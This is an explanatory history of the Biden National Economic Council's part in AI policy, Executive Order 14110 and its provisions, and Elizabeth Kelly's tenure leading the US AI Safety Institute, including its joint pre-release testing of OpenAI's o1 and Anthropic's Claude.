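# The Biden National Economic Council's role in AI policy and the 2023 AI executive order

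## The National Economic Council and technology policy under Brian Deese, 2021 to early 2023

The National Economic Council (NEC) is the White House office that advises the president on economic policy and coordinates it among federal agencies. Under President Joe Biden it had two directors: Brian Deese, from January 2021 to February 2023, and the economist Lael Brainard, from then until January 2025. The council had little to do with artificial intelligence at the start of Biden's term and much more by the end. The administration's main action on AI was Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked on January 20, 2025. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff for policy, led the drafting, with officials from several White House offices. The NEC's contribution is harder to establish, because the council works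 mostly through meetings and internal memos, and much of the public record about its staff consists of officials praising colleagues.

### What the council is

President Bill Clinton created the NEC on January 25, 1993, five days after taking office. *Establishment of the National Economic Council* (1993), his executive order, made the president the council's chairman. The members include the vice president, the secretaries of the main economic departments, the budget director, the national security adviser and the president's science adviser. The council has four functions: to coordinate domestic and foreign economic policymaking; to coordinate economic advice to the president; to keep programs in line with the president's goals; and to monitor how agencies carry them out. Agencies must coordinate their economic policy through the council and give it information on request, as far as the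 law permits. The order does not empower the council to issue regulations or overrule departments, and it keeps the Treasury secretary as the senior economic official in the executive branch.

An executive order established the council, so a president could abolish it with another, though every president since Clinton has kept it. George W. Bush's incoming team nearly abolished it in 2000, as Bledsoe and Mayer recount in *The National Economic Council* (2024), a guide for new White House staff.

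Cabinet members belong to the council, but White House staff run it. Jennifer Nou, a law professor who once worked in the government's regulatory review office, describes how they work in *Presidential Brokering in the Regulatory State* (2025). Staff collect options from the agencies and other White House offices, test the arguments in discussions they moderate, and pass a question upward when necessary. In the formal process, they move a question through successively higher committees, using standard decision memos. Far more often, according to Nou, policy council staff lead a working group instead.

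A policy brief from George Mason University (2024) describes how policy questions move up through the White House. Special assistants to the president first meet with agency officials whose jobs do not require Senate confirmation. Next, a deputy assistant to the president chairs a meeting of the departments' deputy secretaries. The chief of staff then chairs a meeting of the "principals," who are cabinet secretaries and senior White House aides. Questions that remain unresolved go to the president in a memo or a meeting. The White House Transition Project (2017) put the limits on these titles at 25 assistants to the president, 25 deputy assistants and around 70 special assistants. The NEC director is an assistant to the president, the highest of the three ranks. Special assistants, two ranks below, each have a portfolio such as manufacturing or financial regulation and do much of the work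 of convening agencies.

The usual phrase for the council's role is "honest broker." Robert Rubin, its first director, told interviewers that he felt free to argue for his own view as long as he ran the process neutrally. When he disagreed with the labor secretary, Robert Reich, he would invite Reich to join him in briefing the president. Keith Hennessey, a later director, wrote that the job includes giving the president as wide a range of options as possible and making sure he hears his advisers' recommendations, especially when they conflict. In *What is a White House policy council and what does it do?*, Hennessey distinguishes this role from a second one, advising the president on what to decide as an expert. A director does both, and neither leaves much trace in a finished document. If an NEC aide settles a dispute between two departments, the published text includes the settlement but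 doesn't name the aide.

The boundaries between the NEC and other offices are loose. Under George W. Bush, the NEC handled health care bills that went through the Senate Finance Committee, while the Domestic Policy Council, which covers matters such as health and education, handled those that went through the health committee. Bledsoe and Mayer quote one Bush aide as saying the NEC had transportation "if it flew or went on rails." Someone in the chief of staff's office typically decides which office gets an issue. AI did not obviously belong to any one office because it touches labor markets, weapons, civil rights and scientific research.

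### The other White House offices

*The White House*, a Center for American Progress chapter on the legal powers available for dealing with AI, lists the NEC as one of several offices whose work bears on the technology. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science. The National Security Council (NSC), on which Clinton modeled the NEC, coordinates foreign and defense policy.

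The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has more direct powers than any of these. It issues guidance on how agencies award grants, buy goods and use AI themselves, and one of its offices reviews significant regulations before agencies publish them. An NEC official who wanted agencies to change how they bought AI software would have needed OMB to issue the guidance.

As deputy chief of staff for policy, Reed had no regulatory powers, but he had the president's confidence and other offices answered to him. Alondra Nelson, the sociologist who headed OSTP for part of 2022, reported to Reed, according to *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*, a Politico Magazine profile published just after the order. Biden had two other deputy chiefs of staff, one for operations and one for carrying out existing laws, so Reed could concentrate on new policy.

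### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. The president can use one to create committees, set deadlines and direct agencies to use powers that Congress has already given them, but not to give agencies new powers or spend money that Congress has not appropriated. An order can impose duties on private companies only if a statute provides the basis for it.

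Agencies do not always comply with OMB. In 2020 it directed them to list the statutes under which they could regulate AI, as an earlier executive order required. According to the Center for American Progress, the Department of Health and Human Services did so, but most other agencies did not.

Presidents have less control over independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), than over the departments. Congress gives rulemaking power to the commission itself, and the FTC's founding statute allows a president to remove a commissioner only for stated causes such as neglect of duty. Presidents have therefore tended to direct the departments but only "encourage" the commissions. In his order *Promoting Competition in the American Economy* (2021), Biden gave the transportation secretary 45 days to propose a rule on refunds for delayed baggage. On clauses that stop workers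 from joining a rival employer, he wrote that the FTC's chair "is encouraged to consider working with the rest of the Commission."

Some of this restraint came from custom. Biden had asked for nothing as strong as Trump's February 2025 order, which, as Nou notes, required the heads of independent agencies to consult regularly with the NEC, the Domestic Policy Council and OMB and to coordinate their priorities with them.

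A president can revoke a predecessor's executive orders. Trump revoked the competition order on August 13, 2025, with a single operative sentence in *Executive Order 14337* (2025). Regulations that agencies complete under an order are harder to undo, because an agency generally needs a new rulemaking to repeal them.

### Tim Wu and the competition order

Deese, a lawyer, had been a senior adviser to President Barack Obama and, briefly, acting director of OMB. His council's first technology specialist was Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor with a background in antitrust. The White House (2021) announced on March 5, 2021, that Wu would join the NEC as special assistant to the president for technology and competition policy. The other NEC appointees named that day covered labor, manufacturing, transportation and general economic policy, and none had AI in their title.

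Wu had coined the term "net neutrality" in 2002 for the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. He had also worked on competition at the NEC under Obama and written *The Curse of Bigness*, a book against corporate concentration. Reed helped to bring him into the administration, along with Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, two other critics of the large technology companies. Reed kept a mug with their three surnames on his desk.

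At their first meeting in the West Wing, Wu recalled, Reed wrote "TECH POLICY" at the top of a card and listed problems under it, including platform accountability, antitrust, net neutrality and, last, AI. Reed gave him the card and proposed that they see what progress they could make. Wu told this story from memory more than two years later, in *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*, and in admiration of Reed, but it fits what the administration did next. It also suggests that the NEC's technology adviser took his agenda at least partly from the deputy chief of staff's office.

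Biden signed the competition order, Executive Order 14036, on July 9, 2021. The White House counted 72 initiatives by more than a dozen agencies in its *Fact Sheet Executive Order on Promoting Competition in the American Economy* (2021). They covered products and industries from hearing aids to meatpacking, and one group was aimed at dominant internet platforms. Biden did not mention AI, but he announced closer scrutiny of mergers, especially where a large platform buys a young competitor. He also encouraged the FTC to write rules on surveillance and the accumulation of personal data, unfair competition in online marketplaces, and restrictions that keep owners from repairing their own devices.

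The order gave the NEC an unusually formal role. It created a White House Competition Council, with the NEC director as chair and nine other officials, most of them cabinet secretaries, as members. The chair was also to invite the heads of five regulators, including the FTC, as far as their own statutes allowed. Members were not allowed to discuss current or expected enforcement cases. Several departments had to report to the chair by fixed dates. The Treasury had 270 days to assess how large technology firms' entry into consumer finance affects competition, and the Commerce Department had a year to study the market for mobile apps. The order thus entitled Deese to these reports, but it did not let him make the FTC write a rule.

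After the AI order came out, Elizabeth Kelly, an NEC special assistant who had worked on it, said on the Barefoot Innovation Podcast that the competition council and its order were launched in March 2021. She was wrong by four months, since the official text of the competition order is dated July 9. She may have been thinking of Wu's appointment, which was in March.

Wu and Deese have both received credit for the policy from sources with reasons to be generous. *Timothy Wu*, a page from Columbia Law School at his own university, describes Wu as the "architect" of the administration's competition and antitrust policies. Sarah Miller, who ran an anti-monopoly advocacy group, called Deese "instrumental" in the American Economic Liberties Project's *Statement on Brian Deese’s Departure From White House National Economic Council*. The order itself is firmer evidence, because it put the NEC director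 in charge of following it through.

### Chips, privacy and the first AI documents

The council's part in the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes semiconductor manufacturing in the United States, is less well documented. The law matters to the later history because AI developers depend on advanced chips. In his *Statement on the Resignation of Brian C. Deese*, Biden (2023) called Deese's work "critical" to its passage. But he applied the same word to three other large laws in the same sentence, and a farewell statement is weak evidence of who did what. The staff list provides some evidence that the council was involved. The NEC had a special assistant for manufacturing, Elisabeth Reynolds, and a deputy director, Sameera Fazili, whose title covered manufacturing and innovation. Deese's council probably worked hard on the bill, but it is unclear which provisions it shaped.

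Congress made less progress on data privacy. In the summer of 2022 it seemed ready to pass a comprehensive privacy law. Republicans insisted that the bill override California's privacy statute, which Reed had helped to write in 2018, and Californian Democrats, including Speaker Nancy Pelosi, resisted. The White House needed congressional leaders for other priorities and chose not to press the issue. By the end of the year the bill had failed. The Politico profile describes this as a turning point, after which the White House took the lead on technology policy, limited to what a president can do without Congress.

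The administration's two main early documents on AI came from outside the NEC. OSTP produced the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 73-page statement of principles without legal force, which the White House released in October 2022. Nelson worked on it under Reed's guidance, and White House approval took months. NEC staff may well have commented on drafts during that process, but according to Nelson, it was Reed who pressed for attention to algorithmic bias and for plain language. The blueprint addressed problems such as algorithms that unfairly decide who gets credit, but its lighter treatment of law enforcement alarmed advocates worried about police use of facial recognition.

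A few months later the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards, published its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework gives organizations that build or use AI systems voluntary guidance on evaluating and managing the risks. In her podcast interview, Kelly began her account of the administration's AI record with these two documents and did not credit the NEC with either.

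### The change of director

Biden announced Deese's resignation on February 2, 2023, and CBS News reported that his last day would probably be in mid-February (*Brian Deese, Biden's top economic adviser, to leave White House*). On February 14 Biden named Brainard, then vice chair of the Federal Reserve, to succeed him (White House, *President Biden Announces Key Members of His Economic Team*, 2023). She resigned from the Federal Reserve the same day, effective "on or around February 20" (Federal Reserve, *Lael Brainard submits resignation as Vice Chair*, 2023), and took over at the NEC on February 21. Her career had been in macroeconomics and international finance, including time as deputy head of the NEC under Clinton.

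Bledsoe and Mayer report a view that the council tends to be strongest under a president's first director and to weaken under the next. On AI, however, the council's role grew under Biden's second director, Brainard. All the known drafting of the AI order took place during her tenure. The meetings and decisions that led to it date from the spring of 2023 onward, after Deese had left and ChatGPT had made AI a public concern.

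Deese's contribution was the competition and industrial policy that the AI order built on. Kelly made this connection when asked about competition in AI. She began with the 2021 order, then said that training the newest models cost over $100 million, which threatened to shut out small firms. But she said the eight principles that gave the AI order its overall structure came directly from the AI Bill of Rights "and other bedrock documents."

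## Drafting the AI order, spring to October 2023

ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, made AI a priority for the White House within months. In early April 2023, Biden watched in the Oval Office as an aide asked it to turn a Supreme Court case between New Jersey and Delaware into a Bruce Springsteen song. Diamond's CNN story from that June, *From ChatGPT to executive orders*, names three of the advisers in the room: Jeff Zients, who had become chief of staff in February; Reed; and Arati Prabhakar, the head of OSTP. The group also discussed how AI would affect cybersecurity and jobs. A Wired article linked by the newsletter Ben's Bites dates Prabhakar's demonstration for Biden to March and presents it as what prompted the order.

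### A process run by the chief of staff's office

Zients's office took charge of the policy work, and Reed got the assignment. By June the office was preparing federal actions and seeking commitments from companies, Fortune (2023) reported. Reed scheduled meetings on AI three times a week, and Brainard attended regularly, according to Politico Magazine's profile of Reed. A White House official said at the time that "principals" were meeting on the subject two or three times a week, MeriTalk reported in *Biden Preps to Develop Decisive Actions on AI*.

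The most senior officials met on the AI order from the start, and the chief of staff's office, not the NEC, ran the meetings. Brainard seems to have taken part as one adviser among several. On an economic question, an NEC special assistant usually starts with agency staff and passes upward only what they cannot settle.

Officials divided the work by subject. Some listed existing regulations that could apply to AI and looked for gaps. The national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and his staff worked on cybersecurity and on international norms with the G7 countries, while OMB prepared guidance on how agencies should buy and use AI. According to the Politico profile, the economic officials worried that foreign rules would stifle American companies. The European Union was then finishing a comprehensive AI law after more than two years of deliberation.

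On May 4, about ten weeks after Brainard started her job, Vice President Kamala Harris met with four chief executives at the White House: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. The White House (2023) listed ten officials as participants, including Zients, Reed, Sullivan, Prabhakar and Brainard, but the list does not show what Brainard said. Biden dropped in and told the executives that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger." According to the official summary, the main topics were openness about AI systems, ways of testing them, and protecting them from attack. The summary includes jobs in its list of risks but does not mention competition, although critics of concentration in AI worried most about these four companies.

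Officials next worked out a set of voluntary commitments with the companies, and Biden announced the first signatories on July 21. By the fall 15 developers had signed, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Among other things, they promised to let outsiders test their models before release and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. The promises had no legal force, though a senior official told Diamond that the government would use "appropriate methods" to hold companies to them. Biden returned to both subjects in the AI order, requiring the largest developers to report their safety test results and directing the Commerce Department to write guidance on labeling AI-generated content.

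Officials had told Diamond to expect executive orders over the summer, but the work ran into the fall. On June 20, Biden met critics and researchers from outside the industry in San Francisco, including Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology and Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League. Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported in *Biden signing new AI order*, for the Associated Press, that labor and civil rights groups also pressed the White House to address AI's existing harms. That pressure matters in assigning credit, because the order's sections on workers and discrimination had powerful advocates outside the White House.

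On Thursday, October 26, Biden gathered his aides in the Oval Office to go over the final text. The meeting lasted 70 minutes instead of the scheduled 30, in a week that included a mass shooting in Maine, the Israel-Hamas war and the election of a new House speaker. Biden signed the order the following Monday.

### The evidence on Elizabeth Kelly's part

Kelly was the NEC aide most closely associated with the order. Most of the evidence for what she did dates from February 2024, when the Commerce Department appointed her to run its new AI Safety Institute. The department's announcement, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, called her "a driving force behind the domestic components" of the order, and specified competition, privacy, workers and consumers. In the same announcement, Reed called her a driving force behind the whole order. Brainard described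 her as "a key contributor" to its design and implementation. Prabhakar praised Kelly's understanding of how AI affects people and business, but did not mention any role in writing the order.

TIME, citing an unnamed administration official, reported that Kelly had been involved in developing the order from the beginning. The rest of its description of her role came from the announcement.

Tributes like these are weak evidence, and Brainard was praising a member of her own staff, but the department's list of the subjects Kelly worked on deserves more weight than the praise. If the department had simply been inflating her record, it would probably have credited her with the order's safety provisions, because she was about to lead an institute that tests AI models for safety. Instead, it credited her with the other half of the order.

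Her own account, given on the Barefoot Innovation Podcast before the appointment, fits the list. She said she led White House work on financial regulation and on many of "the domestic and economic impacts of technology." She had worked on consumer finance under Obama and then at a financial technology start-up, and she spoke in most detail about lending, fraud and market stability. She probably saw drafts on those subjects, though her portfolio doesn't prove that she wrote any of them.

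Other accounts credit other people. The Politico profile makes Reed the central figure, and the structure of the meetings supports that. In *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*, Landers and Barr (2023) reported for ABC News that the former president had assisted Biden's team. Their main source was an Obama aide. They reported that Obama met industry executives, researchers and congressional leaders, and discussed AI with Biden over lunch in June. Zients called his advice "critical." Despite its headline, the story doesn't describe Obama writing or editing the text.

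Politico reported in December 2023 that staff at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that does much of its work for the government, had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were especially involved in the order's section on safety and security (section 4). Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, relied on that report in a letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress in September 2023. His letter is openly partisan, and much of it accuses the administration of planning to censor speech through AI regulation. The overlap with the testimony is also weaker evidence of RAND's influence than he suggested, because both the order and the testimony could have drawn on ideas already circulating in Washington.

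RAND disputed how much it had done. By Cruz's own account, a spokesperson said it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions.

The RAND account and the Commerce Department's account of Kelly are compatible because they concern different parts of the order. Most likely, outside researchers drafted much of section 4 and Kelly handled the economic sections, while Reed decided what went in. However, none of the tributes links Kelly to a particular provision.

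### Competition: "shall" and "encouraged"

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) opens with eight principles and then assigns tasks to agencies, most with deadlines. Both parts address competition. In section 2(b), Biden committed the government to a "fair, open, and competitive" market for AI and named semiconductors, computing power, cloud storage and data as assets that dominant firms might use against rivals.

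Section 5.3 was meant to put this into practice. Its first sentence required the head of every agency developing AI policy to use the agency's powers to promote competition, as appropriate and where the law allowed. But the order's definition of "agency" excluded independent regulatory agencies, so the requirement did not apply to the FTC, the body with the most experience of policing competition in technology. The FTC was instead "encouraged to consider, as it deems appropriate, whether to exercise" its existing powers, including its power to write rules.

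The section's other requirements were narrower. The Commerce Department had to open the National Semiconductor Technology Center, a research body funded by the CHIPS Act, to start-ups and small firms. The Small Business Administration had to prioritize AI in awarding up to $2 million in bonus prizes, and to check whether its loan programs covered small firms' spending on AI. The prize money was small compared with the cost of training a leading model, which Kelly put at over $100 million.

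Eleven advocacy groups, including the American Economic Liberties Project, complained to Brainard in a letter dated December 4, 2023, and published by Tech Oversight (2023). They welcomed the order's clause on the FTC but said the order did not do enough about competition. They wrote that large technology companies were buying AI start-ups and taking minority stakes in the leading developers, as Microsoft had in OpenAI and Google and Amazon had in Anthropic. They asked the administration to consider publicly run alternatives, rules against discriminating among customers, and structural separation, which would bar a company from owning certain businesses together. They addressed Brainard both as NEC director and as chair of the White House Competition Council, so they evidently regarded AI competition as her responsibility.

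FTC Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya said in November that the agency was already exploring all of the order's recommendations to it, according to Communications Daily's *Bedoya* (2023). In *Biden signs executive order to oversee and invest in AI*, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute commended the order's attention to labor and competition but said that the test would be enforcement.

Free-market critics objected to the order for the opposite reason. Truth on the Market's *The Biden Executive Order on AI* (2023) called it "a recipe for anticompetitive overregulation" and argued that the administration was proceeding without weighing the costs of regulation against its benefits. This criticism fits the security provisions better than section 5.3, which imposed no new duty on any company.

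Kelly argued on the podcast that the order's competition provisions addressed the high cost of entering the market by directing resources to smaller companies and telling every executive agency to consider competition when regulating AI. Her main example of these resources was the National AI Research Resource, a pilot program under section 5.2 to give researchers access to computing power and data. She said it came with $140 million, but the order does not include that figure. She may have been thinking of the $140 million the administration had announced earlier in the year for new AI research institutes.

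She also pointed to OMB's draft guidance on the government's own use of AI, released a couple of days after the order. Under one paragraph, agencies were to consider the effects on competition when buying AI and avoid contracts that would help a supplier favor its own products. This was her best argument, because the federal government is a very large customer. But the guidance covered only the government's own purchases, not the mergers and minority stakes the eleven groups had complained about.

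The soft wording on the FTC also does not prove that the NEC lost an argument, because Biden had used nearly the same wording in his 2021 competition order, for the same legal and customary reasons. The FTC under Lina Khan also needed little persuading.

### Workers, lending, consumers and privacy

Section 6, on workers, assigned most of its tasks to the Labor Department. Within 180 days, the department had to publish best practices for employers, covering job losses, pay, safety and the data companies collect about their staff. It also had to issue guidance reminding employers that they must pay workers for all their hours even when AI monitors the work. The chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, a separate White House office of economists, had to report on AI's effects on the labor market.

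Kelly said that section 6 had "real teeth" because agencies would look for ways to make the best practices a condition of some federal funding. But section 6(b)(ii) only required agency heads to "consider" encouraging employers to adopt the guidelines in their programs, so an agency could have complied fully by considering the idea and rejecting it.

Section 7.3, on civil rights in the wider economy, required some agencies to act and only encouraged others. It said the housing secretary "shall" issue guidance within 180 days on tenant-screening software and the targeting of housing advertisements, while the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau "is encouraged to" do so. On mortgage lending, Biden only encouraged the bureau and the Federal Housing Finance Agency to consider requiring the firms they regulate to check their lending and appraisal models for bias. The Labor Department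 had to publish guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in hiring with AI.

Section 8(a) covers consumer protection and financial stability, two subjects close to Kelly's portfolio. In it, Biden encouraged but did not require independent regulators to consider using all their powers against fraud, discrimination, threats to privacy and risks to the financial system. He also suggested that they clarify what checks companies must make on AI services they buy from others. As an example of the financial risk, Kelly described on the podcast a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon that spread online in May 2023. Stock prices fluctuated until officials corrected the false report.

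The privacy tasks in section 9 were firmer because they concerned the government's own conduct. OMB had to examine how agencies buy and handle personal information from data brokers, and ask the public how agencies could better assess the privacy risks of their systems. NIST had to write guidelines for evaluating differential privacy, a mathematical method that limits how much a published statistic can reveal about any one person. Biden could not restrict what private companies collect without a new law, and he again asked Congress for one when he released the order.

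### The security half

Biden had more legal authority for section 4, which covered safety and security. The 1950 Defense Production Act gives the president powers over private industry for national defense. Under section 4.2, the commerce secretary had to require companies to report to the government if they were developing models that could pose a serious security risk. The companies had to describe their training plans, their protections for a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and the results of tests in which people deliberately tried to make it misbehave.

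Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as a multiplication). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report them if the machines were in one data center, had fast enough connections and could theoretically perform more than 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, training a model with 10^26 operations would take about eleven and a half days.

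So the order required companies above the threshold to report their safety tests, but section 5.3 put no new duties on a company that dominated the market for computing power. Much of this difference came from the available statutes. An existing law let the White House demand information for national defense, but the FTC and the Justice Department's antitrust lawyers held the main powers over competition. Priorities may also have played a part, since an official told reporters the day before the signing that the safety and security tasks had the earliest deadlines.

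### The NEC director's duties under the order

Biden referred to the NEC director four times in the order, always by the formal title of Assistant to the President for Economic Policy:

- Under section 9(a)(iii), OMB had to consult the director, along with the attorney general and the head of OSTP, before asking the public about privacy guidance.
- Under section 10.2(a), OSTP and OMB had to consult the director and three other White House advisers on which AI specialists the government most needed to hire.
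- Under section 11(a), the secretary of state had to coordinate with the director, among others, in leading AI diplomacy outside military and intelligence matters.
- Under section 12(c), the director became a member of the new White House AI Council.

None of these made Brainard responsible for a task. The diplomatic role, probably the most substantial, included developing common regulatory principles for foreign nations, which relates directly to the economic officials' fear of foreign rules.

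The order did assign other White House officials tasks to lead. Prabhakar had to set up a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, and Sullivan shared the job of turning safety guidelines for critical infrastructure into requirements. Reed was to oversee a national security memorandum on AI jointly with Sullivan, convene a task force on hiring and chair the White House AI Council. Even the report on AI and the labor market went to the Council of Economic Advisers rather than the NEC.

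That council's job was to coordinate how agencies developed and carried out AI policy. It had 28 named members besides the chair, most of them heads of departments and agencies, and any member could send a deputy. Reed could create subgroups and invite others, including independent regulators. Brainard thus had one seat on a large body that Reed chaired, whereas the 2021 competition order had made the NEC director chair of the council it created. Reed convened the AI Council on January 29, 2024, three months after the signing, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024).

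The NEC's lack of assigned tasks is good evidence about who would carry out the order but weaker evidence about who wrote it, because the NEC does not run programs or issue rules. Even if Kelly negotiated the wording of section 6 with the Labor Department, the resulting duties would still have gone to the labor secretary.

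## Elizabeth Kelly and the AI Safety Institute, from November 2023

Under the AI order, NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for developing AI safely and for "red-teaming" it, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Biden did not mention an AI Safety Institute in the order. Vice President Harris announced the institute on November 1, 2023, two days after he signed it, in a speech at the US embassy in London. She said the institute would "create rigorous standards to test the safety of AI models for public use," TIME reported. Harris was in Britain for the first global AI Safety Summit. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said at the summit that until then only the companies developing new models had tested them for safety, and that the new American and British institutes would change that.

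The Commerce Department wrote that the institute came about "at the direction of President Biden" to support the department's duties under the order. Some news reports mistakenly credited the order itself with creating the institute. AP, citing the department, reported that Kelly had helped to draft the order "that established the institute," and FedScoop's *Raimondo announces picks for U.S. AI Safety Institute’s director, CTO* contains the same mistake. Because the institute was based on neither a statute nor the order, it survived when Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and his commerce secretary could rename it and change its purpose without asking Congress.

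### The appointment

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named the institute's leaders on February 7, 2024. Kelly became director, responsible for managing the institute and coordinating its work with AI policy elsewhere in the government. Elham Tabassi, who had led the work on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, became chief technology officer, in charge of the technical programs, including research, guidance and evaluations of large language models.

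Kelly's official biography, NIST's *Elizabeth Kelly* (2024), lists a Yale law degree and an Oxford master's in comparative social policy, but no technical research. After the Obama administration, she ran operations at United Income, a financial technology start-up. She then became a senior vice president at Capital One Investing, which bought the company. She advised Biden's transition team before joining the NEC.

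The case for choosing her rests on the institute's need for outside help. It had no power to make a company hand over a model, so its director had to negotiate for access. Other agencies had much of the expertise it needed: the defense and intelligence agencies on cyberattacks, and the departments of Homeland Security, Energy, and Health and Human Services on biological risks. The institute also needed to work with foreign governments, and Kelly had helped lead the administration's talks with allies on AI.

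She made a similar argument herself on July 31, 2024, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In the transcript, CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), she calls herself "one of the driving forces" behind the AI order, whereas the Commerce Department had limited that claim to the order's domestic half. She said the job combined her two kinds of experience because the institute had to move as fast as a start-up inside a government.

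Kelly lacked technical training, an obvious concern because the head of a testing body should be able to judge the tests herself. FedScoop and TIME quoted no critics of her appointment, but all the praise they quoted came from within the administration. Kelly responded to the concern by hiring specialists. Her head of safety, Paul Christiano, co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. With Christiano and Tabassi on the staff, her lack of training probably mattered less than it would have in a smaller team.

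The NEC lost Kelly three months after the order. At CSIS, she referred to Raimondo as her boss, and the department's published job description did not mention reporting to the NEC. If the council influenced the institute after that, it was probably through Kelly's contacts and experience rather than any formal channel.

### Guidance without legal force

The institute published its strategy on May 21, 2024. It planned to test advanced models, write guidance and do research. Kelly admitted that this combination was unusual for a government body. She argued that the three had to go together because even developers could not always explain their models' behavior, and guidance written without new research would soon be out of date.

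All of the institute's work with companies was voluntary. The AI order required companies to report on the largest models to a different part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which had not finished its rules when Kelly spoke in July. The order's reporting threshold did not limit the institute's work. Kelly said that most models on the market had used around 10^25 operations in training, a tenth of the threshold, and that some smaller models were outperforming larger ones on scientific tests, so she wanted to examine any model with a substantial increase in capability, whatever its size.

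A consortium of 280 companies, universities and civil society groups, set up in February 2024, advised the institute. Its members included the leading AI developers as well as health care and financial firms. By July the institute had formed task forces with them on biosecurity, safeguards, and getting organizations to use NIST's risk framework.

On July 26, the 270-day deadline, NIST released final guidance on secure software development, a plan for international work on AI standards and a supplement to the risk framework on generative AI. The institute released its own first major document the same day, a draft on preventing deliberate misuse of advanced models. It contained seven objectives and 21 recommended practices, and the public had 45 days to comment. It mainly addressed fabricated images and recordings, more powerful cyberattacks, and help with making chemical or biological weapons.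 It recommended that developers watch for these risks throughout a model's life, publish more about their tests and safeguards, and give outsiders a way to report problems after release.

Companies could ignore the guidance without penalty, but Kelly hoped their customers would press them to follow it. Her interviewer, Gregory Allen, gave the example of a bank's chief technology officer who reads the guidance and then asks Google or Microsoft to prove that it follows the recommended practices. Kelly agreed, and added that the federal government might use the document the same way when buying AI. This could work when a large customer has a choice of suppliers. It offers less protection against misuse that harms people outside the sale, since a bank has little reason to pay for safeguards against biological weapons. Kelly had planned to finish the guidance by the end of 2024, but the institute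 issued a second draft in January 2025, and the document was still a draft when she left.

### Testing Claude and o1

As of July 2024, the institute had not yet tested a new model before release. It had only general promises from the leading companies, made in the 2023 White House commitments and under a G7 code of conduct. On August 29 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release.

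The institute and its British counterpart then jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the companies released them. They published their findings in November and December 2024. They measured how well each model could assist with biological research, cyberattacks and software development, and also tried to break through Claude's safeguards. In most cases the American testers succeeded, using "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions) that were already public. o1 solved 45 percent of a set of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, compared with 35 percent for the best of the other models tested.

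These results gave the public an outside check on two companies' products. But the testers had limited time, and the institute could not have delayed either release. The safeguard result is also little evidence of a weakness particular to Claude, because jailbreaks worked on other companies' models at the time too.

The British institute was much better funded. Allen put its budget at £50 million a year, about $65 million, and said it already had dozens of technical staff. The American body gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's current budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Under a formal partnership with Britain, Kelly's staff could use tests the British had already built, many of them available to anyone through Inspect, a free software platform.

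### The international network

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes. Japan had announced its institute the previous December, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea were among the others setting one up. Kelly said the network was meant to avoid duplicating work and to "bring the nerds together" after two summits attended mainly by political leaders. She wanted the members to exchange research, agree on how to test models and perhaps run tests jointly, beginning with models that anyone can download.

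American companies also had a commercial interest in this. Allen pointed out that countries might tolerate different levels of risk but could still measure it the same way. Without common measurements, a company would need a separate compliance department, with its own scientific methods, for each market. Kelly agreed that common standards were one of the aims. The network offered economic officials who worried about foreign rules a way to influence those rules without passing any at home.

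Kelly's institute hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The network still exists but has dropped "safety" from its name, and it appears in NIST's news listings as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

### Kelly's move to Anthropic

Kelly announced on LinkedIn that she would leave on February 5, 2025, about two weeks after Trump took office. She wrote that the institute's future was "bright." Reuters reported that the new administration had not said what it planned to do with the institute.

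She later joined Anthropic as head of beneficial deployments. Concordia's speaker biography, *Elizabeth Kelly*, describes the job as working to ensure that AI benefits all humanity. Anthropic was one of the two companies whose models the institute tested while she ran it.

Moves like this raise two concerns. An official who hopes to work for a company may go easy on it, and one who has already moved can bring it confidential knowledge of its competitors. Both apply to Kelly to some degree, since her staff had early access to OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's. But she was not a regulator and could not approve or block a product. The institute also published an unflattering result about Claude's safeguards, and it did the testing jointly with a foreign government's staff, who would have been hard to influence. Someone with her experience had few other places to continue the same work,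 particularly after a change of party in the White House.

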